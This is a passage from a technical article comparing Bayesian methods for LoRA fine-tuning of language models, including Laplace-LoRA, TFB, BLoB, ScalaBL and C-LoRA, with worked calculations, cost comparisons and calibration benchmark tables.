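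For a LoRA matrix, one of these factors is tiny, but the other has 4,096 rows and columns, as many as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only its ten or so most important directions and update them with each new example, without ever building the full matrix. The table shows the effect for a matrix $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns.

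| Description of the curvature | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Every pair of weights | 1.07 billion |
| Two full Kronecker factors | 16.8 million |
| Small factor in full, ten directions of the large one | 41,024 |
| Diagonal only, with no links between weights | 32,768 |

The diagonal version is the simplest, but Yang and colleagues found that it didn't consistently improve calibration. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that a diagonal approximation is limited when weights are strongly correlated.

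### From uncertain weights to a lower confidence

One way to use the Gaussian would be to draw adapters from it and run the model with each. Yang and colleagues instead linearize the network, meaning that they treat each logit as a straight-line function of the adapter's weights near $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x) + J^{\top}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

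$J$ holds the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights. They cite earlier studies in which linearizing the network usually gave better predictions than sampling the weights. Weights drawn from the Gaussian can land where the parabola no longer describes the real network, and linearizing avoids running the network at those weights.

A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so the logits for a question have their original values as means and a covariance of

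$$\Lambda = J^{\top}\Sigma J$$

If a single weight has a variance of 1 and the logit changes by 2 for each unit change in that weight, the logit has a variance of 4. Because the logit's sensitivity to a weight depends on the question, the same weight uncertainty can have a large effect on the logit for one question and none for another.

Finally, the method draws sets of logits from this Gaussian, applies softmax to each and averages the probabilities. Take a yes-or-no question on which the best-fit adapter prefers "yes" by 3 logits, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%. With a variance of 4, the standard deviation is 2. A logit one standard deviation higher, at 5, raises the confidence only to 99%, but a logit one standard deviation lower, at 1, reduces it to 73%. Because confidence has less room to rise than to fall, averaging lowers it. A standard formula, the probit approximation,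 gives the size of the drop for a logit $m$ with variance $v$:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}, \quad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi v}{8}}$$

With $m = 3$ and $v = 4$, $T$ is 1.60, so the logit shrinks to 1.87 and the confidence falls to about 87%. A variance of 0.25 would give a confidence of about 95%, and a variance of 25 would give about 71%.

In this approximation, $T$ acts as a temperature that differs from question to question. Laplace-LoRA can therefore lower confidence most where the training data are least informative, and it can change which answers rank as most reliable. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it can't move confidence across 50% on a two-option question, so it can't correct a wrong answer there.

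Yang and colleagues use random draws in their experiments because the probit formula ignores how the logits vary together. Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" each have a variance of 4. If they always rise and fall together, their difference is certain and the confidence should stay the same. If they vary independently, their difference has a variance of 8 and the confidence should drop. The formula uses only the two separate variances, so it gives the same confidence in both cases. It performed worse than sampling from the full covariance.

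### What Laplace-LoRA costs and where it can fail

Building the curvature estimate takes little extra compute. Yang and colleagues built it ten times in each fine-tuning run, which added 2% to 14% to the running time and 1% to 5% to memory use. They expect a single estimate, which is all a developer needs, to add about 1% to the running time.

These figures don't include answering questions, when the software has to compute $J$ for each question. With four options and 6 million adapter weights, $J$ has 24 million entries. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that computing gradients at test time limits Laplace-LoRA where memory and processing power are scarce. It also criticizes the memory needed for the Kronecker factors and the further approximation needed to shrink them.

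Free text would make the problem much worse, because the full method would need gradients for tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. Yang and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where only the logits for a few options matter.

Applying the approximation only to the last layer saves computation, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that most practical versions do this. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) fine-tuned the small model BERT with LoRA but fitted the Gaussian only to the final classifier, and simplified it further by using a diagonal curvature. The effect on calibration was modest. Yang and colleagues also found that treating only the last layer helped less reliably than treating the whole adapter.

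The Gaussian also describes the posterior only near the adapter that training found. If two very different adapters fit the data equally well, the posterior has two peaks, and the Laplace approximation misses one of them. An ensemble of separately trained adapters is more likely to find both.

Treating $A$ and $B$ as separate layers introduces another error, because the model uses only their product. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged, but a curvature estimate that ignores the link between them doesn't account for this. In a toy adapter with one weight in each matrix, both equal to 1, ignoring this link nearly doubles the estimated variance of the output when the data outweigh the prior. Tuning $\lambda$ may hide some of this error, but a single number can't correct it in every direction.

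### Training-Free Bayesianization

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TFB, a method that does not use the curvature. TFB adds as much random noise to a trained adapter's weights as it can without noticeably changing the model's performance.

The noise needs careful scaling because many pairs of matrices have the same product. TFB first rewrites the adapter in a standard form. It splits $B$ into $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^{\top}$, a singular value decomposition, and replaces the two matrices with $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^{\top}A$, which have the same product as before. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to $A'$, with a standard deviation in row $i$ of

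$$\Omega_i = \frac{\sigma}{d_i}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.004 and the adapter has two rows, with $d_1 = 4$ and $d_2 = 0.5$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in the first row and 0.008 in the second. When the model multiplies by $B'$, both standard deviations become 0.004. The noise is therefore equally strong in every direction the update can reach, and equivalent adapters get the same noise.

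One value of $\sigma$ applies to every layer. TFB looks for the largest value that satisfies

$$\bigl|\,\ell(\sigma) - \ell(0)\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

where $\ell$ is the average NLL on a set of anchor examples. Shi and colleagues used 500 anchor examples and a tolerance of 0.3% of the original loss. If the loss without noise is 0.500, it may move to anywhere between 0.4985 and 0.5015. They searched between 0.001 and 0.015 by repeated halving. The first trial is the midpoint, 0.008. If that changes the loss too much, the next trial is 0.0045, and if not, it is 0.0115. Five trials narrow the range to about 0.0004.

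The search runs the model without computing gradients, which keeps memory use low, but it can take longer than training the adapter. On an A100 graphics card with four examples at a time, the search took 1,203 seconds for the smallest dataset, while training took 338 seconds. For the largest dataset, the search took 1,452 seconds and training took 6,489.

Predicting with TFB is slower than with an ordinary adapter because TFB averages the predictions of ten noisy copies. On 7,173 test questions, TFB took 1,114 seconds and the ordinary adapter took 118. Adding noise only to the last layer reduced TFB's time to 182 seconds, since the software can compute the earlier layers once and reuse their outputs.

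### Is the result a posterior?

Shi and colleagues call the distribution of noisy adapters an approximate posterior and support this with a theorem. Variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior, chooses the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\ell(\sigma) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q \,\|\, P\bigr]$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $q$ is from the prior $P$. The theorem states that for every positive $\beta$ there is some limit on the loss for which TFB's search gives the same $\sigma$. It assumes that the loss curves upwards around the trained weights and that the prior is wide enough.

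The prior in this theorem is centred on the trained weights, so it depends on the fine-tuning data, although a prior should describe what was plausible before training. Laplace-LoRA instead centres the prior on an adapter that leaves the model unchanged, but the prior's width may also be fitted to the data.

The choice of $\beta$ matters too. Bayes' rule requires $\beta = 1/N$ for $N$ training examples, whereas a tolerance of 0.3% corresponds to whatever $\beta$ happens to match it. The gap can be estimated by assuming that noise raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma^2$ and that the prior is very wide. With $k$ noisy weights, the best $\sigma$ minimizes

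$$\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma^2 - \frac{k}{N}\log\sigma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{N}$$

so the loss should rise by $k/2N$. For 100 noisy weights, that is 0.05 with 1,000 examples and 0.005 with 10,000. A fixed percentage ignores both numbers. A single rank-8 matrix $A$ with 4,096 columns has 32,768 weights, and with 10,000 examples the formula would allow a rise of 1.6. Guessing blindly among four options costs only 1.39, so the simple assumptions must break down well before that point. Still, the calculation suggests that TFB adds much less noise than Bayes' rule would with such a wide prior.

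The noise values the search found do not clearly shrink with more data. Under the same assumptions, the width of a posterior shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The largest dataset has about 15 times as many examples as the smallest, so its noise should be roughly a quarter as large. For ordinary adapters, $\sigma$ was 0.0045 on the smallest dataset and 0.0041 on the largest. For adapters trained with weight decay, it was 0.0045 and 0.0051. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

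TFB can use correct answers to label the anchor examples, but in the main experiments Shi and colleagues used the adapter's own predictions. This raises a further doubt, because the search then measures how much noise the adapter can take before its predictions drift from those it made without noise. The correct answers influence only the centre of the distribution, through the original training.

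In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues also show that TFB's uncertainty grows away from the training data. They trained a network on 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, with $x$ between −4 and 4, and copies of the network with noise added to their weights disagreed more outside that range. But weight noise can have this effect wherever the training data lie. In the line $y = wx$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in $w$ gives $y$ a standard deviation of 0.1 at $x = 1$ and 1 at $x = 10$, even if all the training data were at $x = 10$.

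"Posterior" therefore seems too strong a word for the output of TFB, except in the loose sense that $\beta$ and the prior can be chosen to fit. The word suits Laplace-LoRA better because its curvature adds up over the training examples and differs between directions, although its several approximations make the word less accurate. TFB may still improve calibration, which doesn't require following Bayes' rule. But the mutual information of its samples measures how easily an answer changes under noise of a fixed size. Before treating that as a sign of missing knowledge, a developer should check that it is higher on questions the training data didn't cover.

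## Learning a distribution over adapters during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA and TFB start from a finished adapter and estimate how much its weights could vary. If fine-tuning has already made the logits too large, the estimate centres on an overconfident adapter. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this two-stage approach inevitably approximates the posterior less well than learning its centre and spread together. BLoB learns both during fine-tuning, as do several later methods. To answer a question, these methods all run the model with several sampled adapters and average the probabilities, as in any Bayesian model average.

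### Ensembles and dropout

The simplest way to get several adapters is to train a LoRA ensemble by fine-tuning the same frozen base model several times with different random seeds. The seeds change the starting values of $A$ and the order of the training examples. Every $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted models all behave identically at first, but they end with different weights. Disagreement between their predictions on a new question is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

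The software should average the adapters' probabilities, because averaging their logits can hide disagreement. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 5 higher than the logit for "no" in one adapter and 1 lower in another. Their probabilities for "yes" are 99% and 27%, which average 63%. Averaging the logits first puts "yes" ahead by 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

Three adapters for Qwen2.5-7B have 11.3 million weights in total, so they take little storage, but training them takes three times as long as training one. The adapters also share a base model, a dataset and a tendency to overfit, so they may all make the same confident mistake. A checkpoint ensemble saves training time by keeping several snapshots from one adapter's training run, but these are likely to be even more alike.

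Dropout can produce varied predictions from a single adapter. In the usual software for LoRA, it sets each number entering the adapter to zero with probability $p$ during training and divides the others by $1-p$, so that the average stays the same. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on and averages the predictions from several runs. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with Monte Carlo dropout that used ten runs and $p = 0.1$.

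This noise can be very weak. At $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation of each input's contribution is a third of its size. But in a sum of 3,584 equal contributions, most of the variation cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 0.6% of the total. The cancellation matters less when the contributions have different signs. The developer chooses $p$ in advance, so the amount of noise is the same after training on 600 examples as after 9,000. In early tests, ensembles and dropout improved only slightly on ordinary LoRA.

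### The variational objective

Variational inference lets the data determine the noise. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each weight, and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(\theta)\,\|\,P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\bigr] = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(\theta)\,\|\,P(\theta)\bigr] + \log P(\mathcal{D})$$

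The last term does not depend on $q$, so training only needs to minimize the other two, which are the expected loss on the training data and the divergence from the prior. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the divergence is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \log\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_p} - \frac{1}{2}$$

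The $\mu^2$ term works like weight decay. The logarithm penalizes certainty, because the divergence grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A larger $\sigma$ adds more noise, which usually makes the fit worse, so training settles on a $\sigma$ that balances the two effects.

Training needs the slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but a random draw has no slope. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing the randomness separately:

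$$\theta = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Once $\epsilon$ has a value, $\theta$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the draw is 1.5, so the weight is 0.65. If the loss has a slope of 2 at that weight, its slope is 2 with respect to $\mu$ and 2 × 1.5 = 3 with respect to $\sigma$. The next draw might be −1.5, which gives a weight of 0.35. If the loss has a slope of −1 there, its slope with respect to $\sigma$ is −1 × −1.5 = 1.5. Both draws push $\sigma$ down because the loss has a minimum between the two weights, while the divergence pushes $\sigma$ up.

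If the loss were an exact parabola, this procedure would give a single weight the same variance as the Laplace approximation. Real losses have other shapes, and variational training evaluates them at sampled weights, not only at the mean. If the loss rises steeply a short distance from the mean, some samples will land on the rise, and training can move the mean away from it.

The mean-field assumption, which gives each weight independent noise, tends to make $q$ too narrow. If two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 under the true posterior and their correlation is 0.9, the best independent Gaussian gives each a standard deviation of only 0.44. A wider one would put too much probability on combinations of weights that fit the data badly.

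### BLoB

BLoB stands for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation. It adds Gaussian noise to the matrix $A$ and none to $B$. Leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor, it samples a weight matrix as

$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ E), \qquad E_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $M$ holds the means of the entries of $A$, $\Omega$ holds their standard deviations, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Training updates $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$ together and draws the noise once per step.

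Wang and colleagues leave $B$ without noise because LoRA relies on $B$ starting at zero. If both matrices were noisy, their product would add random changes to the base model before the adapter had learned anything, and these would average out only over an impractical number of samples. When they gave both matrices the same initial noise, training failed on all six datasets. Training worked once they made the noise on $B$ a hundred times smaller, but this version needed twice as much extra memory and was less well calibrated in most of their tests.

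A random $A$ and a fixed $B$ still make the full weight matrix random. Two entries in the same column of $W$ vary together because they depend on the same column of $A$, while entries in different columns vary independently. The covariance within column $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{i'j}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}B_{i'k}\,\Omega_{kj}^2$$

Each column may have thousands of entries, but with a rank of 8 it can vary in at most eight directions. BLoB therefore cannot express uncertainty about changes that $B$ cannot produce.

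Wang and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable prior on the full matrix, the divergence equals the divergence for $A$ alone, which takes much less computation. This prior's covariance is built from $BB^{\top}$, so it changes whenever training updates $B$. As with TFB, the term "posterior" therefore applies only loosely.

BLoB speeds up training in two ways. Examples in the same batch would normally share one noise matrix, so BLoB uses Flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the noise to give each example its own version with little extra computation. BLoB also writes each standard deviation as a square, $\Omega_{ij} = G_{ij}^2$, because the noise starts small and has to grow within a short fine-tuning run. When the standard deviation is 0.01, the divergence has a slope of about −20 with respect to $G$, compared with about −1 with respect to $\rho$ in the more common softplus form,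 $\log(1+e^{\rho})$. In a test that minimized only the divergence, the noise reached its final level after about 5,000 steps with squares and nearly 100,000 with softplus.

### ScalaBL

$\Omega$ is as large as $A$, so BLoB's extra parameters increase with the width of the model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* introduces ScalaBL, which places a short random vector between the two LoRA matrices:

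$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \epsilon)\,A, \qquad \epsilon \in \mathbb{R}^{r}$$

The idea comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits $A$ into two matrices of directions and a vector of $r$ strengths. One matrix of directions can merge into $B$, and the other takes the place of $A$. Training then learns $A$ and $B$ without noise, and a mean and a standard deviation for each strength.

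For a layer with 3,584 inputs and a rank of 8, BLoB learns 8 × 3,584 = 28,672 extra numbers. ScalaBL learns 2 × 8 = 16, regardless of the layer's width. Qwen2.5-7B has 57 such layers in these experiments, so BLoB learns 1.6 million extra numbers in total and ScalaBL learns 912.

ScalaBL's noise is also much more limited than BLoB's. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight components, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and changes the output in response. ScalaBL can vary only the strength of each response, while BLoB can also vary the patterns.

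The difference matters for inputs that the adapter has not learned to detect. Take an adapter with one component and two inputs, where $A = (1, 0)$, $B = 1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Input | Adapter's output with ScalaBL | Adapter's output with BLoB |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The adapter's response to the second input is zero. If the training data never varied that input, the right weight for it is unknown, and BLoB's noise reflects that uncertainty. ScalaBL multiplies the zero response by a random number, so the result is always zero. In a real model, an unfamiliar question would rarely give exactly zero in every layer, but ScalaBL's noise still shrinks as the adapter's response does. ScalaBL therefore captures epistemic uncertainty about how strongly to apply what the adapter has learned, but much less about what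 it might have failed to learn.

Because ScalaBL has so few random numbers, it can drop the mean-field assumption with little extra computation and learn how all eight strengths in a layer vary together. When the researchers tried this, the ECE was higher than with independent noise on five of six datasets, so a more flexible posterior does not guarantee better calibration.

### Bayesian-LoRA

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random and allow the noise to take shapes other than a Gaussian. They borrow from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarize a large set of unknown quantities by a few "inducing" variables. Each LoRA matrix has its own small inducing matrix $U$, with 9 rows and 9 columns in the main experiments. For $A$, sampling has three steps:

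$$U_0 \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(m, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\bigr), \qquad U = T_\phi(U_0), \qquad A = T_r\,U\,T_c + \lambda\,\Sigma^{1/2}\epsilon$$

The method first draws 81 independent Gaussian numbers and passes them through a normalizing flow $T_\phi$, an invertible function that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one. The matrices $T_r$ and $T_c$ then expand the result to the size of $A$, and the method adds noise to each entry. It samples $B$ in the same way and multiplies the two matrices as in ordinary LoRA.

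The flow has to be invertible so that the divergence remains computable. If a function stretches a region to twice its size, the probability density there halves, and the training objective includes a correction for this stretching. Another term in the objective covers the noise in the last step. For each entry of $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lambda^2 - 1 - 2\log\lambda\bigr)$$

which is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.81 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

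Each sampled adapter is one that training might have produced, and the distribution of adapters is the same for every question, so the noise represents epistemic uncertainty. If the noise shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. Lin and colleagues checked this by training a version with no flow and almost no noise, and its accuracy and ECE matched ordinary LoRA's to within the variation between runs.

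The flow seems to help accuracy more than calibration. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, removing it reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points but raised the ECE only from 5.7% to 5.8%. Using four layers of flow instead of the usual one lowered the ECE to 4.9%. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence by itself, so the method's calibration may not be due entirely to the posterior.

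### C-LoRA and random masks

In BLoB, ScalaBL and Bayesian-LoRA, the distribution of the adapter's weights is the same for every question. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, make it depend on the input. They place a random $r \times r$ matrix between $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + B\,E_x A, \qquad E_x \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(x), \Omega(x)^2\bigr)$$

In each layer, a small neural network takes the $r$ numbers that come out of $A$ and computes a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $E_x$. With a rank of 8 and the researchers' 64 hidden units, this network has about 8,900 parameters, however wide the language model is. Noise in one layer changes the input to the next, so the noise in later layers also depends on earlier draws.

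Rahmati and colleagues say that C-LoRA models only aleatoric uncertainty. After training, $A$, $B$ and the small networks are fixed, so there is no distribution over what the model might have learned from other data. The researchers suggest adding one to model epistemic uncertainty as well.

A developer who applied the mutual information formula to C-LoRA would therefore mistake disagreement between samples for epistemic uncertainty, even though the disagreement comes from noise that C-LoRA models as a property of the question.

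The label also depends on how well the small networks have learned to identify ambiguous questions. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the noise they predict may instead reflect a shortage of data. The training objective also doesn't make them predict more noise for unfamiliar questions, because the training data contains none. As in ScalaBL, the random matrix acts only on the output of $A$, so an input that $A$ maps to zero gets no noise in that layer.

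DALorRA uses random masks on the adapter's ranks. In general, masking a rank removes one of the adapter's components completely:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,A, \qquad m_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

Masking the ranks of an eight-rank adapter gives each layer at most 256 versions. If the mask keeps each rank 90% of the time, the strength of each component has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Masking therefore resembles ScalaBL with large, fixed noise, and it also misses uncertainty on inputs where the adapter has no effect.

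Disagreement between masked versions shows how much an answer depends on individual components. It can estimate epistemic uncertainty if the answers that depend on only one or two components are also those the data support least. If the masking probabilities were fixed in advance, as in ordinary dropout, the noise would not shrink as the dataset grew. Learning the probabilities from the data could avoid this problem.

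### Training and prediction costs

Learning a distribution adds little time or memory to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that on LLaMA2-7B, BLoB took 10% to 18% longer to train than ordinary LoRA and used 2% to 13% more memory. ScalaBL has far fewer parameters than BLoB but saves little time or memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL used 22.8 gigabytes and took 1,050 seconds to train, compared with 23.5 gigabytes and 1,064 seconds for BLoB. On the 32-billion-parameter version, it used 2% less memory and took 7% less time than BLoB. C-LoRA trained for 1,500 to 2,000 steps while its competitors trained for 5,000, but it set aside a fifth of the training examples to choose when to stop.

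Lin and colleagues compared several methods on one dataset, WinoGrande-M, with ordinary LoRA as the unit.

| Method | Runs per question | Training time | Training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three separate adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BLoB | 4 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
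| Laplace-LoRA | 1, plus gradients | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.4 |

(The ensemble needs three times the memory only if the developer trains all three adapters at once.)

Bayesian methods need a lot of computation at prediction time, even when they add few parameters, because almost all of the computation goes into running the frozen base model. When ScalaBL changes eight numbers in the first layer, that layer's output changes, and the software has to recompute every later layer. Ten samples therefore require ten runs through about 7 billion weights, whether the method draws eight random numbers per layer or 28,672. The ScalaBL paper acknowledges that its predictions take as much computation as BLoB's.

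A developer can avoid the extra computation by merging the average adapter from BLoB or Bayesian-LoRA into $W_0$, as with ordinary LoRA, but the model then no longer samples adapters. Restricting the noise to the last layer, as in TFB's faster version, lets the software reuse the earlier layers' outputs across samples. Otherwise, the only way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples, which makes the confidence less stable. If the probability of an answer varies between adapters with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over ten has a standard error of 0.06, so the same question could get 70% one time and 76% the next. With three samples, the standard error is 0.12.

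Averaging next-token probabilities over several adapters takes more computation for free text than for a multiple-choice question, which needs only one token. With ten adapters, a 200-token answer requires 2,000 token steps instead of 200, and the software has to store ten versions of the model's intermediate results.

Published timings depend heavily on the software. Wang and colleagues found that BLoB with ten samples took 9 to 11 times as long as ordinary LoRA, about as long as ten separate runs should take. Lin and colleagues measured 6.3 times with only four samples. Their own method took less than three times as long as ordinary LoRA with four samples, which is possible if the graphics card has spare capacity to run samples in parallel. The results for Laplace-LoRA differ even more. On WinoGrande-M, Lin and colleagues measured a prediction time 4.4 times that of ordinary LoRA, while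 Wang and colleagues measured 33 times. A developer would need to time these methods on the intended hardware.

### How the settings shape the reported uncertainty

Developers often give the divergence a weight $\beta$, as in TFB's theorem. Because the loss here is a total, not an average, Bayes' rule requires $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times.

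Reducing the weight on the divergence is tempting because the divergence is summed over every noisy parameter. If the noise on a parameter has a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, that parameter contributes 1.81 nats. The 28,672 noisy parameters in one BLoB layer would contribute about 52,000 nats, and the eight in a ScalaBL layer about 14. For comparison, guessing on all 640 two-option questions in the smallest dataset gives a total loss of 444 nats. At full weight, BLoB's divergence would far outweigh the loss on the data and push most of the noise up to the prior's standard deviation.

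Suppose again that the loss is a parabola with a total curvature of $F$ over the training data. The noise that minimizes the objective is then

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{F/\beta + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

The table gives the resulting standard deviation for a weight that the data constrain and for one that does not affect the training answers.

| Prior's standard deviation | $\beta$ | Noise with a curvature of 96 | Noise with a curvature of zero |
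|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.2 |

For the constrained weight, $\beta$ matters more than the prior. The unconstrained weight keeps the prior's standard deviation, as in Laplace-LoRA. Answers to unfamiliar questions are more likely to depend on unconstrained weights, so the uncertainty reported for those answers may largely reflect the prior standard deviation that the developer chose before training.

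BLoB's prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 0.25 and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. They changed the learning rate for the divergence in proportion, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. ScalaBL uses a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum $\beta$ of 0.1. The two priors aren't directly comparable, because BLoB's applies to the entries of $A$ and ScalaBL's applies to the strengths of whole components.

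BLoB also changes the weight of the divergence during training. The weight doubles from each batch to the next, so about half of the total falls on the last batch of a cycle. This lets the adapter fit the data before the noise grows. The length of the cycle comes from a formula that treats small datasets as larger and large ones as smaller:

$$L^* = 100 \cdot L_0^{\pi/8}$$

A dataset of $L_0 = 640$ examples counts as about 1,265, and one of 9,430 counts as about 3,640. The larger dataset is almost 15 times as big, but its data count only about three times as much against the prior. Wang and colleagues adopted the formula to make training more stable across datasets. The formula also makes BLoB's noise shrink less with more data than Bayes' rule implies.

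C-LoRA departs further from the usual pattern by adding a separate divergence term for every training example, so the prior's influence grows with the dataset instead of fading. This suits aleatoric uncertainty, which more examples should not remove, but it means the choice of prior matters even with a large dataset.

The initial size of the noise matters because fine-tuning may stop before the noise has settled. BLoB's standard deviations start between 0.00125 and 0.0025, about a hundredth of the prior's. Starting this small avoids disrupting early training, but the noise then needs time to grow. If a developer halves the number of steps or lowers the learning rate for the divergence, the noise may stop growing too early, and the model's predictions will show less uncertainty after training on the same data.

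BLoB uses a different optimizer for each of the two parts of its objective. AdamW, which adjusts its step sizes as it trains, fits the data, while plain gradient descent reduces the divergence at its own learning rate. The final noise therefore depends on the balance between the two learning rates as well as on the objective. A developer who changes either rate should check calibration again on held-out examples, although part of the Bayesian approach's appeal was not needing such examples.

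## What benchmarks show about Bayesian low-rank methods

On small multiple-choice tests, most Bayesian versions of LoRA produce far better calibrated models than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their advantage over temperature scaling, which fits a single number, is much smaller, and on some datasets temperature scaling does better. Researchers have tested these Bayesian methods much less on free text.

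### The shared test

Most papers on these methods follow the six-dataset test that Yang and colleagues used for Laplace-LoRA. In WinoGrande-Small and WinoGrande-Medium, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, usually with four options, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. All six datasets have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and WinoGrande-Small has 640.

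The evaluator rescales the next-token probabilities of the option letters to add up to one. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and other tokens share the remaining 0.50, the model's confidence in A becomes 0.60. The papers report accuracy, NLL and ECE with 15 bins. They give ECE in percentage points, so an ECE of 20.1 is an average gap of 0.201 between confidence and accuracy.

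The test sets are small too. ARC-Challenge has about 300 test questions, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is about 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues also used the public validation questions as their test set. Choosing a method's settings on those questions and then reporting results on them will make the method look better than it is.

The usual scores leave out AUROC. This is a serious gap, because ranking answers better is the main advantage a posterior could have over temperature scaling.

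### Results on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* tests seven methods of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, with eight random seeds for each. The table gives the average ECE for five of the methods.

| Method | WinoGrande-Small | WinoGrande-Medium | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 20.1 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
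| Ensemble of three adapters | 19.1 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 13.3 | 4.8 | 37.9 | 33.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| BLoB | 7.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| ScalaBL | 8.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On WinoGrande-Small, BLoB and ScalaBL more than halve the ECE of ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy stays at about 79%. ScalaBL nearly matches BLoB with far fewer extra parameters. Its largest loss of accuracy is 1.4 points, on OpenBookQA. Monte Carlo dropout, which the table omits, had an ECE of 20.2 on WinoGrande-Small, so it didn't improve calibration there.

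The ordinary adapters trained for 5,000 steps with four examples each, or 31 passes through WinoGrande-Small, which gave them plenty of time to overfit. Stopping earlier would probably leave less overconfidence to correct, although Yang and colleagues expect Laplace-LoRA to help even then.

The NLL results on WinoGrande-Small are less impressive. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 1.94, far worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving both options 50%. BLoB and ScalaBL both scored 0.51, which shows that they corrected the damage from overconfidence. But a model with ScalaBL's accuracy of 78.6% would score 0.52 if it gave every answer 78.6% confidence, so the two methods' confidence was hardly more informative than their overall accuracy. On WinoGrande-Medium, ScalaBL scored 0.40, clearly better than the 0.48 that constant confidence would give.

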